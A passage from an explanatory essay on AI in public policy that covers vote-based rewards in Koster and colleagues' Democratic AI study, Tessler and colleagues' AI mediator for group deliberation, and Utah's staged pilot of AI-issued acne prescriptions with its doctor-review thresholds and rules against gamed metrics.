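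The spring tournament's questions also differ from the ones that matter most in policy. Questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter had answers within about five months. A government wants to know what a policy would change. Suppose an agent forecasts that rents will rise 5% if a city relaxes its building limits and 12% if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, whatever the city does. An agent can be very good at predicting events and still be wrong about the effects of decisions.

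### Votes as a reward

Forecasts can't settle what a government should aim for, so some researchers have used people's votes as feedback. Koster and colleagues tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew and then paid out. The experiment compared rules for dividing the payout, and players voted for the rule they preferred.

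The researchers first trained simulated players to behave and vote as people had. An AI system then tested rules on the simulated players, with their votes as its reward. Using simulated players allowed many more elections than real people would take part in. The rule the system found reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who kept most of their money. When new groups of people compared this rule with rules that humans had designed, it won a majority of votes.

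Players in this game vote within an hour, after experiencing both rules. Voters in a real city usually judge a policy before its late effects arrive, and they can't experience the alternative. Under majority voting, a rule can also win by pleasing most players at the expense of the rest. A rule that pays three players 12 coins each and the fourth nothing would beat one that pays everybody 10 by three votes to one, although it pays out less in total. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger to minorities and presented their system as a research method, not a way to govern.

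In a 2025 follow-up with a different game, Koster and colleagues rewarded the system for the players' total returns instead of their votes. They then studied its rule and wrote a simpler one that people could understand, which players preferred to the system's.

### AI as a mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had members of small groups each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the statements that ranked highest. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

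The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together afterwards. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the comparison doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Group members also wrote to the system instead of talking to one another. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a false belief about what a policy would do.

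The system gets fast feedback by asking members whether a statement represents their views, which they can decide in a minute, instead of whether the policy it supports would work. Their approval is a good measure of success if the aim is to summarize opinion fairly. As a measure of good policy, it is another surrogate outcome, and nobody has shown how well it predicts later results.

### Utah's staged trial of AI prescribing

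A government can also design a policy so that useful feedback arrives early, while mistakes are still easy to correct. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system uses photographs and medical information to choose from a list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

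Oversight loosens in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a different schedule, in which two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage and later reviews are weekly and then monthly.

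The state lets a system move to the second stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it has not missed any case that its rules required it to stop. If a severe adverse event occurs, independent prescribing pauses and full review by doctors resumes.

The first stage can detect common mistakes. If doctors would agree with only 90% of the system's decisions in the long run, the system has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. Rare harms are much harder to find. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once among 500 patients.

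Doctors' agreement with the system is also a surrogate outcome. It is known within a day, whereas acne treatments often take weeks to work. A doctor who sees the system's suggestion first may also be inclined to accept it. To find out whether the pilot improves health, the state would need to follow patients over time and compare them with similar people who saw a doctor or went untreated.

Some of Utah's rules make its measures harder to game. A company might look more successful if its system referred fewer patients to doctors, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements to ensure that companies gain nothing from reducing referrals. The office also corrected a weak measure in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, even if 240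 were for one common type of drug and only ten were for a riskier one. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it moves to lighter review.

Staged oversight suits acne treatment because cases are frequent, mistakes usually show up soon, and patients can stop using a cream. It is much less suited to Rittel and Webber's motorway. A city could relax building height limits in one district first, but it would still wait years for the new flats and couldn't easily remove them if the policy failed.

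Oversight of the pilot is also disputed. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the state supervises its prescribing pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval, which a state can't waive. Data from more patients will show how often doctors agree with the system, but it won't settle how much risk is acceptable in return for easier access to care, or who has the authority to decide.
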